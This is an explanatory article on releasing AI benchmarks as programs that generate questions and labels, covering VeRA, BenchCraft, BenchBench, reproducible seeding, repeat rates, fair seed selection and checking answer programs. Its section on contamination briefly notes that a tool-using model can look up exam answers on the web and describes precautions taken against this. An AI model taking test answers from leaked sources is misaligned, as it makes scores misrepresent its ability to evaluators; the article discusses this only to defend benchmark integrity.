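# Publishing AI benchmarks as executable specifications instead of fixed question lists

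## What is published when a benchmark is released as programs instead of questions?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It is usually a fixed list of questions, each with a label, which is the answer counted as correct. A researcher puts the questions to a model and reports the share of responses that match the labels. Because everyone uses the same list, scores from different laboratories and years are comparable. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems with 1,319 test questions. AI researchers also use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that adds 30 problems a year.

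A benchmark released as a specification suite includes programs that write the questions and compute the answers, rules for drawing a test, and records of the makers' own checks. Anyone who wants to test a model draws a set of questions from the suite, and a later draw need not repeat any of them. The most fully worked-out example is VeRA (Verified Reasoning Data Augmentation), which turns existing mathematics problems into programs. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first appeared early in the year, and a third version, with corrections, followed in November.

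### Why a fixed list wears out

Models improve until a fixed list of questions can no longer be used to tell them apart. By the end of 2024, the leading language models scored above 90% on MMLU, until then a popular broad test of academic knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test meant to stay hard. They drew on nearly 1,000 subject experts, offered $500,000 in prizes, and sent a question to human reviewers only if the best models of the day failed it. About 13,000 questions reached the reviewers, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts. The team published 2,500 questions and kept a further set private to catch models that had merely fitted the public one. OpenAI's model o1 scored 8.0% on the full public set. Two models that cannot read images did somewhat better on the text-only questions, and the stronger of them scored 13.4%.

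Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with the post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model's score on the exam as 74.2% with tools such as web search. The exam therefore went from nearly unsolved to about three-quarters solved in about 22 months. o1 had no tools, but tools probably account for only a small part of the rise. Notes on Anthropic's testing, titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, report that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

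Differences between models are very small when scores are near the maximum. Cheng and colleagues gave 16 models the 15 problems from one AIME 2024 paper, five times each, and the top four models scored within 1.4 points of one another. Each model gave 75 responses, so a single response was worth 1.3 points.

Questions on a public list, or their answers, can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A developer can add them on purpose, or they can arrive unnoticed with the web text used for training. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. According to the notes in *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic took precautions against this in its run with tools. It blocked web pages known to discuss the exam, had a second model read the transcripts, and regraded as wrong any answer that had evidently come from such a page. Even without leaked questions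 or answers, models can learn a list's typical phrasing and answer format. A high score on an old list may therefore reflect reasoning or familiarity, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Fixed lists also give researchers little control over the mix of problems, a complaint Ebrahim (2026) makes about tests for bug-fixing software in *Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair*. The usual lists, such as Defects4J and SWE-bench, consist of faults collected from existing projects, so the balance of fault types and difficulty depends on what those projects happened to contain. A researcher who wants to know whether a repair tool struggles with a certain kind of fault, at a constant level of difficulty, can pick out a subset of the list. But subsets quickly become small, and when one is empty the only remedy is to build another benchmark. Ebrahim adds that a bigger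 list improves coverage and delays contamination but solves neither problem.

### One question as a program

Cheng and colleagues introduce their idea with a child's sum. Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 of them to Bob; how many are left? This is the source problem, an existing question with a known answer, 3. To turn it into a specification, one first decides what can vary while the problem stays the same. The names can, and so can both numbers. Each becomes a slot, a blank in the text, and the text with its blanks is the template:

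> {giver} has {n} apples and hands {k} of them to {friend}. How many apples does {giver} still have?

An assignment is one set of values for all the slots. Two short programs go with the template. The generator picks an assignment, and the answer program checks that the assignment makes sense and computes the answer. In Python they could look like this:

```python
def generator(rng):
    n = rng.randint(2, 99)
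    k = rng.randint(1, n - 1)
    giver, friend = rng.sample(NAMES, 2)
    return n, k, giver, friend

def answer_program(n, k, giver, friend):
    if not (0 < k < n < 100) or giver == friend:
        return False, None
    return True, n - k
```

Suppose the generator picks 37 for n, then 12 for k, which must be from 1 to 36, and takes Priya and Tom from the list of names. The filled-in question is how many apples Priya has left if she starts with 37 and gives 12 to Tom. The answer program receives the same four values, checks that 12 is between 0 and 37 and that the names differ, and returns 25. The question and its label, 25, form an instance. If the values had been 12 apples and 37 given away, the program would have returned False and no question would have been produced.

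The questions that one specification can produce form a family. In this one, 4,851 pairs of numbers satisfy the rule, and a list of 20 names raises the number of questions to about 1.8 million. Only 98 answers are possible, and each is found by a single subtraction. Memorizing that Alice keeps 3 apples doesn't help with new instances, but a model that can subtract gets every instance right. Drawing more instances won't keep such a model from a perfect score, so someone has to write a harder family. Cheng and colleagues make even the apple problem harder by letting the giver buy m more at a store, which changes the answer to n − k + m. VeRA accordingly has both equivalent specifications, which keep the computation of the source problem, and hardened ones, which change it.

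The generator also determines how often each question appears. The one above picks n first and k second, so it produces the pair (2, 1) once in 98 draws on average and the pair (99, 1) once in 9,604. If it instead chose evenly among all 4,851 pairs, the family would keep the same questions and labels, but a typical test would contain larger numbers. Publishing the permitted ranges without the generator would not specify these frequencies.

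In symbols, let θ be an assignment, G the generator, T the template and V the answer program. One draw consists of three steps:

1. θ = G(r), where r is a source of random numbers;
2. x = T(θ), the text that the model sees;
3. (v, y) = V(θ), a validity flag and the label.

The pair (x, y) enters the test only if v is true. VeRA fixes r with a random seed, the number that determines a pseudo-random generator's output, and uses a published rule to derive that seed from the item's identifiers.

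The answer program computes the label y from θ alone, without using the finished question x. Nobody has to read the question to find its answer, so labeling the thousandth instance takes no more work than labeling the first. But if the template omits a number that the answer program uses, the label will be correct for a different question from the one written. The makers therefore have to test the wording as well as the code.

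The same three steps work for harder material. A geometry problem from AIME 2024 concerns a triangle with circumradius R = 13 (the radius of the circle through its corners) and inradius r = 6 (the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it). The line from corner A to the center of the inner circle is perpendicular to the line joining the two centers. The contestant has to find the product of the two sides that meet at A, which is 468. The specification turns R and r into slots and keeps the perpendicularity condition. Under that condition the product is always 6Rr, so the answer program computes 6Rr and returns 420 for R = 14 and r = 5. The validity check matters more here than in the apple example. No triangle has an inradius larger than half its circumradius, so a generator without this check would produce questions about impossible triangles.

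Writing such an answer program takes more than changing the numbers in a problem, because a person or model has to solve the problem in general, while a contestant only has to solve one instance of it.

### The fields of a specification

A VeRA specification is a record with up to eight fields, including the template and the two programs. The apples example can illustrate each field.

| Field | What it holds | For the apples |
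|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Source problem, generator, version, and position in the sequence of draws | Apple problem, generator 1, version 1, draw 17 |
| Slot schema | Type and range of each slot, and relations between slots | Whole numbers with 0 < k < n < 100; two different names |
| Template | Question text with blanks | The sentence about apples |
| Generator | Program that picks an assignment | Picks n, then k, then the names |
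| Answer program | Program that checks an assignment and computes the label | Returns n − k |
| Base assignment | Values that give back the source problem (equivalent specifications) | Alice, Bob, 5 and 2 |
| Modification rationale | What changed from the source problem, and why (hardened specifications) | The giver buys m more apples, which adds a step |
| Validation record | Outcomes of test runs, model judgments and expert audits | The base assignment gives 3, as it should |

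The base assignment allows the programs to be checked against a known answer. When the answer program runs on Alice, Bob, 5 and 2, it must return 3, or the specification fails. A hardened specification can't be checked this way because nobody has published an answer to the altered problem, so Cheng and colleagues have to check it in other ways.

The slot schema deliberately repeats limits that the generator and the answer program already contain. Cheng and colleagues require every constraint to appear in both the generator and the validity check, and one of their toy examples shows why. In it, there are *a* rows of *b* objects with *c* objects left over, where *a* and *b* run from 2 to 20 and must differ. The label is *ab* + *c*, so the assignment (5, 4, 3) gives 23. In the first version's code, the generator adds 1 to *b* whenever the two numbers are equal, so if both are 20, *b* becomes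 21. The answer program accepts this assignment because it tests only whether *a* and *b* differ. The label is still correct, so the error is harmless here, but *b* is outside its range. The third version describes a generator that chooses *b* from the values still permitted once *a* is known, and an answer program that checks all the limits.

### What goes into the release

The first version of VeRA lists four things to publish: the specifications, the rules for sampling from them, the rates at which candidates passed the checks (with the categories of failure), and the identifiers of the instances used in a reported test.

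An outsider can draw questions using the specifications and the sampling rules. Instance identifiers, rejection logs, and records of validation and repair are audit artifacts, which let other people check a suite. The identifiers pin down which questions a score refers to. Without them, a reader cannot tell which of a suite's possible questions, which may number in the millions, produced a published percentage. The acceptance rates show how much the makers threw away. If a pipeline proposes ten questions and six fail, the test consists of the remaining four, which may well be easier or plainer than the original ten, and a reader who sees only those four cannot tell. The reason for a failure matters too. In VeRA's pipeline, a candidate can fail because its code does not compile, the generator finds no valid assignment, the answer at the base assignment is wrong, or the finished text is ambiguous.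 A high rate of ambiguous texts would be more worrying than a high rate of coding errors, which has little bearing on the questions that remain.

The release should also include a version number. Because the labels come from code, a one-line edit to an answer program can change the correct answers to thousands of questions. To prevent silent changes, the rule of versioned semantics requires a new version for any change to what is asked or what counts as correct, and every score must be reported with its version.

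Cheng and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write the specifications for the main equivalent sets and all the hardened ones, with up to 20 proposals per source problem. In the first version, they put the cost at roughly $100 for the 1,319 grade-school problems of GSM8K, or about eight cents each, and about $3,000 for 270 AIME contest problems, or about eleven dollars each. Once a specification has passed its checks, generating another instance takes milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The specification costs are very low compared with the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam, but the comparison slightly favors VeRA because people had already written its source problems.

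*VeRA*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, publishes finished questions as well as code. Its abstract lists datasets that human experts audited, with 220 equivalent items and 2,187 hardened items. These datasets are fixed lists and will age like any other, but they are still worth including because experts can vouch for questions they have read, and nobody can read the unlimited number of questions a program can generate.

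Programs that generate test questions existed before VeRA. Procgen (2019) generates video game levels to test how well agents play levels they did not train on. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues report that GSM-Symbolic uses 100 templates written by hand from GSM8K problems, and that Functional MATH covers 41.2% of a harder benchmark with hand-written code. RV-Bench, Putnam-AXIOM and VAR-MATH also put variables into existing problems. TemplateGSM uses a language model to write new grade-school templates, while DyVal, DARG and AutoLogi generate tasks from graphs or logical rules. VeRA mainly adds wider coverage. Its pipeline automatically produced specifications for all of GSM8K and two years of AIME, and for 89% of Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set of contest-level problems.

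### Specifying a whole test set

A VeRA specification describes one problem and leaves open what else is in the test. Ebrahim starts from the other end, by describing the test and leaving the individual problems open. The tasks are program repairs, in which a tool receives code with a bug and has to produce a fix. Before any task exists, the researcher declares six things about the set:

- the program context, such as the programming language, the libraries and the kind of algorithm;
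- the types of fault;
- how the faults get into the code (a language model can write them, a mechanical edit can introduce them, or they can come from a project's history);
- which fixes are admissible, for instance only a single continuous edit;
- the criterion for a correct repair;
- the difficulty, stated as structural requirements on the code.

Most bugs have several acceptable fixes, so a program can't compute a single correct answer as it can when counting apples. The benchmark instead needs a checker, a program that decides whether a submitted response is correct, typically by running tests on the repaired code. (The term "verifier" covers both answer programs and checkers.) Ebrahim treats the choice of checker as part of the specification because it affects the scores. A wrong fix can pass a weak set of tests, and a researcher who suspects this can swap in a stricter checker without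 changing the rest of the specification.

Five components turn the declaration into tasks. The Slot Scheduler picks the combination of requirements for the next slot, Ebrahim's term for an unfilled place in the test set. The Prompt Builder writes those requirements into a prompt. The Generator, a language model, returns a correct program, a copy with a bug, and a set of tests. The Validator, which is deterministic code, checks the result against the specification. The Corpus Manager removes duplicates, tracks the quotas, and sends the reasons for each rejection back to the Prompt Builder so that the next attempt can address them. Ebrahim insists on keeping the Generator and Validator separate, arguing that a language model cannot objectively judge its own output.

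In one example, the scheduler requested an easy task with a wrong logical operator, in code that accumulates values. The model wrote a function that accepts a score if it is at least the minimum *and* at most the maximum, and a faulty copy that uses *or* instead. The faulty copy accepts every score, provided the minimum is not above the maximum. The specification also required at least five tests and a mutation score of at least 80%, meaning that the tests catch at least that share of deliberately damaged copies of the program. These tests caught all of them. The stored item includes its measurements and a hash of the specification, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so each item can be traced to the exact requirements under which it was accepted.

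BenchCraft is Ebrahim's implementation of the scheme for single Python functions. In a pilot, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks across 12 fault types, six algorithm families and three difficulty levels. Each of the three runs had a target of 36 items, and the Validator and Corpus Manager admitted 33, 35 and 34. As far as the automatic checks could determine, all 102 admitted items had the fault type that the scheduler had requested. The mean mutation score was 95.0%, and the tests ran 98.7% of the lines of code on average.

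The pilot is small, since a run of 36 items can cover at most a sixth of the 216 combinations the declared categories allow. Six items are missing because the system used up its permitted attempts. If such failures occur mainly on awkward combinations, the finished set will be easier than its specification implies, so a release of this kind ought to publish the gaps along with the items. Ebrahim cautions that the results do not establish that the tasks are correct beyond what the checks cover, or that the bugs resemble those of real projects. The mutation score is based on only three kinds of damage. "Difficulty" refers to the structure of the code, and Ebrahim has not yet shown that repair tools do worse on the difficult items, which is mainly what a user of the benchmark would want to know.

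*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design on a larger scale to compare how well language models write tests. It distilled four existing benchmarks into "domain cards", published files that list the topics, the vocabulary and any requirements on language or images. Several models then wrote test sets to quotas for topic, question format and difficulty, with extra batches wherever a quota fell short. They produced 16,669 items, of which 14,893 passed the filters. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% to 14.1% depending on the model. The quotas control the mix of questions but do not ensure that the reference answers are correct, because the model that writes a question also writes its answer. About 22% of the responses to the surviving items could not be graded by exact comparison, so another language model graded them against a rubric.

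BenchCraft and BenchBench call a language model for every new item, whereas VeRA uses one only before the first item is generated, and this affects what a release has to contain. Anyone with a BenchCraft specification and a stored item can repeat the checks that admitted the item without calling the model again. But running the specification again will probably produce different tasks, and Ebrahim promises only that they will follow the same distribution. Testing a second repair tool on identical tasks therefore requires the stored items. For VeRA, the programs and a short list of identifiers are enough to reproduce the same tasks.

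## How can two people draw exactly the same test?

Two laboratories that compare models on a specification suite have to ask the same questions, although the questions don't exist until someone runs the programs. They can do this with a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes a long sequence of numbers that looks random but depends only on the random seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Banks mentions in *random module gives same results across all configurations?* that the number of a game in the card program FreeCell is a random seed, so two players who enter the same number get the same deal.

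### From identifiers to a question

Cheng and colleagues give every VeRA instance its own random seed, in three steps:

1. Hash the source problem's identifier, the generator's identifier and the sampling index, which is the instance's position in the sequence of draws. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed size. The same text always gives the same number, and a small change to the text gives an unrelated one.
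2. Start a pseudo-random generator with that number as its random seed.
3. Run the specification's generator on the resulting sequence to draw the instance.

The generator needs its own identifier because GPT-5 may propose several programs for one source problem. In the first version, this identifier contains the proposal number.

A toy hash, small enough for pen and paper, shows the whole path. Let the source problem be number 7, the generator number 1 and the sampling index 17. Start from 0. For each identifier in turn, add it to the running result, multiply by 31, and keep the remainder after division by 101:

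- (0 + 7) × 31 = 217, remainder 15
- (15 + 1) × 31 = 496, remainder 92
- (92 + 17) × 31 = 3,379, remainder 46

The toy pseudo-random generator multiplies the latest number by 12, adds 5, and again keeps the remainder after division by 101. Starting from a random seed of 46, it produces 52, 23 and 79. The family is the earlier one with *a* rows of *b* objects plus *c* more. Dividing the next number in the sequence by the count of permitted values leaves a remainder, which gives the chosen value's position in the list, counting from 0.

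| Slot | Permitted values | Next number | Remainder | Value picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 to 20 (19 values) | 52 | 14 | 16 |
| *b* | 2 to 20 without 16 (18 values) | 23 | 5 | 7 |
| *c* | 1 to 10 (10 values) | 79 | 9 | 10 |

The question is how many objects there are in 16 rows of 7 plus 10 more, and the label is 122. Anyone who starts from 7, 1 and 17 gets the same question. With sampling index 18, only the last line of the hash changes, to (92 + 18) × 31 = 3,410 with remainder 77. The question then becomes 3 rows of 10 plus 7 more, and the label is 37.

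The toy hash has 101 possible results, so it can reach at most 101 of the family's questions. Cheng and colleagues instead use a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common one, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. The programmer must also put a separator between the identifiers, because otherwise problem 1 with generator 12 and problem 11 with generator 2 both begin with "112". The third version adds the version number to the identifiers that fix a draw, which matters when someone repairs a specification.

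### Why each instance gets its own random seed

A simpler design would use one random seed for the whole test and draw the numbers for all the questions from one long sequence, but then a change to how one question is generated could alter the questions after it. In the toy example, the numbers after 52, 23 and 79 are 44, 28 and 38, so the second question would have 8 rows of 13 objects plus 9 more. If the makers later let the generator choose the kind of object as well, each question would need a fourth number. The first question would keep its arithmetic and use 44 to choose the object, such as apples. The second question would then start at 28 and become 11 rows of 4 plus 8 more, and every later question would change too.

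Rejected assignments cause the same problem. If the answer program rejects an assignment and the generator tries again, the second attempt uses random numbers that would have gone to the next question. A slightly stricter validity check should change only a few instances, but it changes every question after the first new rejection.

VeRA's rule confines such changes to one instance. Index 18 has its own random seed whatever happened at index 17, and the makers can add or remove source problems without changing the others. A laboratory can also regenerate the 900th instance without generating the 899 before it, or divide the work among several machines. A change to an instance's own generator can still alter that instance. If the apples program picked the names before the numbers, the same random seed would give a different question.

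### What breaks repeatability

The hash guarantees only that two people start from the same random seed. The software then has to turn that seed into the same question for both of them, and several common programming habits can prevent this.

Two people can draw different tests if the specification uses a shared source of random numbers. The functions in Python's `random` module all take their numbers from a single hidden source. If a specification calls them directly, any other code in the same process that draws a random number shifts the sequence, and parallel threads can shift it unpredictably. VeRA therefore passes each generator program its own seeded source. In the first version, however, the sandbox also allowed generated programs to import `random`, so a carelessly written one could have used the shared source instead. Drawing each instance twice, in separate processes, would expose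 most mistakes of this kind.

Software versions are a less obvious problem. The apples program in the previous section calls `randint` and `sample`, and neither is guaranteed to give the same results in the next version of Python. Python's *random*, the module's reference page, lists only two guarantees across versions. If the developers add a new way of seeding, they will keep a compatible one, and `random()`, which returns a fraction between 0 and 1, will still produce the same sequence with it. Debian's *random.rst*, a copy of the page for Python 3.14, has the same guarantees. The results of other functions may change, and some have. Python 3.2 introduced a new method for picking whole numbers because the old one was slightly uneven. When a user reported the resulting differences as a bug, rhettinger (2017), a Python developer, replied that "the downstream algorithms are allowed to change."

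A suite can avoid this by computing whole numbers from `random()` alone, for instance as `int(random() * n)`, roughly as Python did before version 3.2. The unevenness that bothered Python's developers is far too small to matter when n is 19.

NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work in Python, has its own random functions and an even narrower guarantee. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* promises the same sequence only when the random seed, the calls, the NumPy build, the environment and the machine are all the same. Even asking for five numbers at once may not give the same five as asking for one number five times. The developers may change the sequences in any feature release to make the functions faster. They have frozen an older interface, `RandomState`, and will not even fix its errors, but its sequences can still differ between machines and builds. NumPy's earlier policy promised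 more, but NumPy's *NEP*, a 2018 proposal for a new policy, conceded that the old one "overpromises compatibility", since two builds of the same version could produce different sequences.

Python's built-in `hash()` function is salted for text, which means Python mixes in a new random value each time it starts. Implementing VeRA's rule with `hash()` will therefore produce a different test each time. SHA-256 has no salt, so it gives the same result everywhere. Passing a group of identifiers straight to the seeding function also used to change the test between runs. Kowalski, in *Results of random.seed() call with integer argument should be claimed deterministic*, quotes a warning about this from the Python 2 documentation and reports tests suggesting that whole numbers are safe. Since version 3.11, Python has refused groups of identifiers as random seeds. The salt can also change the order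 of items in a Python set, so a program that samples names from a set should first sort them into a list.

Floating-point arithmetic, the computer's approximation to decimal numbers, can give slightly different results on different processors. A tiny difference in a label is usually harmless, because VeRA's first version accepts numerical responses within 0.001 of the label. But if a validity check requires a computed length to exceed some bound, and the length falls almost exactly on it, one machine may accept the assignment while another rejects it and draws again, leaving the two with entirely different questions. Using whole numbers and exact fractions avoids the problem wherever the mathematics allows them.

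Time limits make the outcome depend on the computer's speed. VeRA allows 300 seconds to find valid assignments for a proposed specification, so a proposal can time out on a slow machine but be accepted on a fast one. Such timeouts were rare in the first version, at 0.7% of runs on contest problems from Beyond-AIME, but limiting the number of attempts instead would have been repeatable.

Steps that use a language model are the hardest to repeat. VeRA draws its instances without one, but models help decide which of them enter the published sets. One model checks each finished question for contradictions and ambiguity, and for hardened questions another judges whether the computed answer is right. In the first version's run on Beyond-AIME, the first check rejected 3.1% of instances, and the judge rejected 44.0% of the hardened candidates that the answer program had accepted. Someone who has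 the programs but not these verdicts would draw a much larger and less carefully filtered set. Running the judge again may give different verdicts, and the company that provided the model may have retired it. The makers therefore have to publish the list of accepted instances.

### Regenerating questions and archiving them

The alternative is to store the finished questions and labels. A thousand questions of 500 characters take up only about half a megabyte. An archive also stays the same when Python, processors or language models change, whereas no program is guaranteed to keep producing the same questions. But outsiders cannot tell from an archive alone whether the published programs produced its questions.

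Makers can get both benefits by publishing the archive with a checksum for each item, a hash of its exact text and label. An outsider can then regenerate the items from their identifiers and compare the checksums. If they all match, the programs and the archive agree. If one differs, the outsider knows which item to inspect, although the cause may be as trivial as an extra space. A single checksum for the whole file would show that something differed, but not which items or how many. For reporting a past score, the archived text should settle any disagreement, because it is what the models saw.

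Regenerating a test also requires a record of the software used. For the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for programs that solve problems with yes-or-no variables, CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* provides the source code that selected the problems, the random seed (2026), and the exact version of the C library on the computer that ran the code (glibc 2.40-26 on Fedora 41). A reader who uses the same library version and gets a different selection can rule out the library as the cause.

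### How soon a family repeats itself

The programs in these examples all produce finite families of questions. The rows of objects have 19 choices for *a*, 18 for *b* and 10 for *c*, so the family has 19 × 18 × 10 = 3,420 assignments. VeRA draws each instance independently, so the same assignment can come up twice.

It happens sooner than one might expect, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. If all N assignments are equally likely, the chance that n draws contain no repeat is

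(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/N).

The chance of drawing no repeats falls to one half when the number of draws, n, is about 1.18 times the square root of N, the number of possible questions. With N = 3,420, that is about 69 draws. The chance of a repeat is 49.9% after 69 draws and 50.9% after 70. A test of 500 draws would contain about 465 different questions and 35 repeats.

Questions can be almost the same without being identical. Four rows of five objects and five rows of four require the same multiplication, so the family has only 1,710 different calculations, and a repeated calculation becomes more likely than not at 49 draws. Repeats come sooner if the generator produces some values more often than others. If all 4,851 pairs of numbers in the apples family were equally likely, a repeated pair would become more likely than not at about 82 draws, but the program favors small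 numbers, so this happens after little more than 50. Some families have in effect only one member, because VeRA found no working specification for 11 Beyond-AIME problems and its pipeline restates the source problem instead.

A repeated question adds little information about a model, and a score that counts it twice looks more precise than it is. The makers can skip repeats by a fixed rule, such as moving on to the next unused sampling index, or, for a small family, list all the assignments and shuffle them. Either way, they should publish the rule, because two laboratories that handle repeats differently will get different tests.

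### Who picks the random seed?

A repeatable draw can still be unfair. Suppose a model answers 70% of a suite's questions correctly on average. On a test of 100 questions, its score will typically vary by four or five points from draw to draw. A tester who tries 20 draws and reports the best can expect a score of about 78%, and one who tries 100 can expect about 81%. Anyone could still reproduce the result from the published identifiers. Under VeRA's rule, the tester can pick a different draw without choosing a random seed, for example by using sampling indices 4,001 to 4,100 instead of 1 to 100. A tester could also make a rival's model look bad by reporting its worst draw.

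The simplest remedy is to fix the choice in advance by a convention that leaves nothing to personal preference, such as the first 100 indices or the year number, as in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition. But everyone, including the models' developers, can then work out the questions before the test.

A commitment keeps the questions secret for longer. The tester picks a random seed, attaches a long random string, and publishes the hash of the two together. After the test, the tester reveals both, and anyone can check that they give the published hash. Without the random string, a developer could hash candidate seeds until one matched. (Checksums have the same weakness, since anybody with the program for the rows of objects could hash all 3,420 questions and identify a withheld one.) A commitment prevents the tester from switching seeds after seeing the results, but the tester can still search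 for a favorable seed beforehand or decline to reveal a draw that turned out badly.

Public randomness closes the first of these gaps by taking the choice away from the tester. SMT-COMP is an annual competition for SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) describes how the competition obtains its random seed. Each entrant submits a whole number with its solver. The organizers add up these numbers, leaving out those for their own solvers, and keep the remainder after dividing by 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824). They then add one hundred times the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index, dropping any remaining decimals. If the entrants' numbers added up to 1,400,002,037 and the index opened at 20,000.55,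 the seed would be 326,260,213 + 2,000,055 = 328,260,268.

This works because nobody could adapt a solver to the result once the index had opened. Final versions of the solvers were due on June 10, 2026, and the rules let the organizers start after the exchange opened the following day. An entrant who knew everybody else's number could have chosen the total, but could not have chosen the next morning's share prices. SMT-COMP used the same index in 2016, so the method is at least ten years old.

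SMT-COMP uses a random seed to select existing problems from a public library. From a category with more than 1,000 problems, the organizers take 500 plus a tenth of the number above 1,000, so a category of 6,000 contributes 1,000. In large categories they first pick one problem from each new group of related problems, then choose the rest uniformly at random. The same seed controls a scrambler, which slightly alters the text of each problem so that solvers can't recognize it by its surface features. The selection script is public, but Winterer and colleagues also allow the organizers to remove problems they consider inappropriate or uninteresting.

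VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that prove properties of neural networks, is closer to a specification suite. A typical task is to prove that no small change to a given image will make a network classify it differently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances, such as one network with 100 images. The organizers ask people who propose a benchmark to include a way of generating instances from a random seed, so the benchmark doesn't depend on one set of images.

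In VNN-COMP 2025, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. They could still prepare for each benchmark in general, and the team behind the tool NNV adjusted its method from one benchmark to the next. In the 2026 schedule, proposers had to submit new benchmarks by May 8, and teams had until June 30 to finish the scripts that run their tools. This gave teams more than seven weeks to study the kinds of problem in the benchmarks. Allowing that preparation is fair when a tool is meant for those kinds of problem.

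VeRA's rule would need one addition to work in the same way. As published, every input to the hash is public and permanent, so the first instance of each family is always the same for everyone. After the developers have fixed the models, a tester could add a public number to the inputs, such as a stock index on a date announced in advance. The first version's settings include a base seed that could hold this number, although the published formula leaves it out. Fixing the models may be harder, because a company can change a model behind an online service without telling anyone. The tester therefore needs a dated version that the company promises not to alter, or a copy of the model.

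Even an honest draw can favor one model by chance. Cheng and colleagues recommended in their first version that testers draw at least five independent sets, give all models the same ones, and report the average and the spread. The extra sets are easy to generate, but the tester has to run every model five times as often.

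## How do we know that the computed answers are right?

One answer program labels every question in its family, so Cheng and colleagues argue that its makers have to validate it only once. They call this amortized correctness, after the accounting practice of spreading a one-time expense over several years.

Costs behave the same way. Suppose that writing and checking a specification costs C_synth and drawing one question costs C_sample. If N questions come from the specification, each of them costs

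C_synth / N + C_sample.

At VeRA's cost of about $11 per AIME problem, the cost per question falls from $11 if a tester draws only one to little more than 1.1 cents if the tester draws 1,000. The formula leaves out the cost of having experts read the questions, which turned out to be necessary for part of VeRA.

An error in an answer program can affect every question the program labels. One wrong label on a fixed list of 1,000 questions changes a score by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the 1,000 questions come from 20 families of 50, an error in one family's program can mislabel 5% of the test. A model that reasons correctly loses those points, and a model that makes the same mistake as the program gains them.

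### A triangle that cannot exist

A correct formula can still produce a bad question, as the triangle problem from AIME 2024 shows. Let O and I be the centers of the outer and inner circles, with radii R and r. IA is perpendicular to OI, and the answer is the product AB · AC. The hint in LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME II Problem 10* leads to the formula in three steps:

1. The triangle AIO has a right angle at I, and its longest side OA is a radius of the outer circle. By Pythagoras, IA² = R² − OI².
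2. Euler's theorem gives the distance between the two centers of any triangle: OI² = R² − 2Rr. Therefore IA² = 2Rr.
3. In any triangle, AB · AC = IA² + 4Rr. Here that comes to 6Rr, or 468 for R = 13 and r = 6.

The third step uses the triangle's area. Let a be the length of BC and s half the perimeter. A standard formula gives IA² = AB · AC · (s − a)/s, so AB · AC exceeds IA² by AB · AC · a/s. The triangle's area equals both rs and AB · AC · a/(4R), so this difference is 4Rr.

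Random Math's *problem 10* derives 6Rr differently, without Euler's theorem. It first shows that BC must be the average of AB and AC, then computes the area in two ways. Any triangle with that property can also serve as a test case for the program. For example, if AB = 13, BC = 14 and AC = 15, then R = 8.125 and r = 4. The program returns 6 × 8.125 × 4 = 195, which equals AB × AC = 13 × 15.

Now suppose the generator picks R = 10 and r = 6. The formula gives 360, but no such triangle exists. Euler's theorem would make OI² equal to 10 × (10 − 12) = −20, and a squared distance can't be negative. An answer program needs to check that R ≥ 2r, and without that check it returns 360 with no sign of trouble. A model that correctly points out the impossibility would then get no credit, while one that applies the formula without thinking would get full marks. (Strictly, R has to be greater than 2r.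 When they are equal, the triangle is equilateral and the two centers coincide, so there is no line OI.)

Running the program on the source problem would not expose the missing check, because 13 is more than twice 6.

### One phrase with two answers

In the hardened version of this problem, a different angle replaces the right angle. The example in VeRA's first version uses R = 15, r = 5 and a 60° angle between IA and OI, and its printed answer is 600. Whether 600 is correct depends on what "the angle between IA and OI" means.

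Euler's theorem gives OI² = 15 × 5 = 75, so OI = 5√3. Let x be the length of IA and φ the angle at I in the triangle AIO. By the law of cosines,

225 = x² + 75 − 2 · 5√3 · x · cos φ.

The first version takes φ itself to be 60°. The equation becomes x² − 5√3·x − 150 = 0, and its positive solution is x = 10√3. Then IA² = 300, and adding 4Rr = 300 gives 600.

A reader could also treat IA and OI as directed segments, from I to A and from O to I. IA starts at I and OI ends there, so if their directions differ by 60°, the angle inside the triangle is 120°. The equation becomes x² + 5√3·x − 150 = 0, with the positive solution x = 5√3. Then IA² = 75, and the product is 375.

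Both triangles exist and fit the wording. VeRA's first version also includes an example with R = 38, r = 10 and an angle of 75°, which a language model had picked as the hardest of its group. The example's labeled answer is 2,755.94, but the other reading gives about 1,987.34.

The source problem is not ambiguous, because the two readings agree at 90°. This also makes the error hard to catch, since a test that sets the hardened program's angle to 90° and checks for 468 would pass under either reading. The third version of VeRA mentions an angle convention for this problem. A question like this has to state the convention in its text, because the model being tested is given nothing else.

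### Six layers of checks

VeRA's checks fall into six layers:

1. The specification must contain all the required fields, and both programs must compile.
2. The programs must run without errors on a small batch of assignments, and the generator must find valid assignments without discarding too many.
3. For an equivalent specification, the answer program must return the published answer at the base assignment.
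4. A language model reads the finished questions and rejects contradictory or ambiguous ones.
5. For a hardened specification, a language model acting as judge must be able to tell the computed answer from wrong ones.
6. Human experts audit the finished questions.

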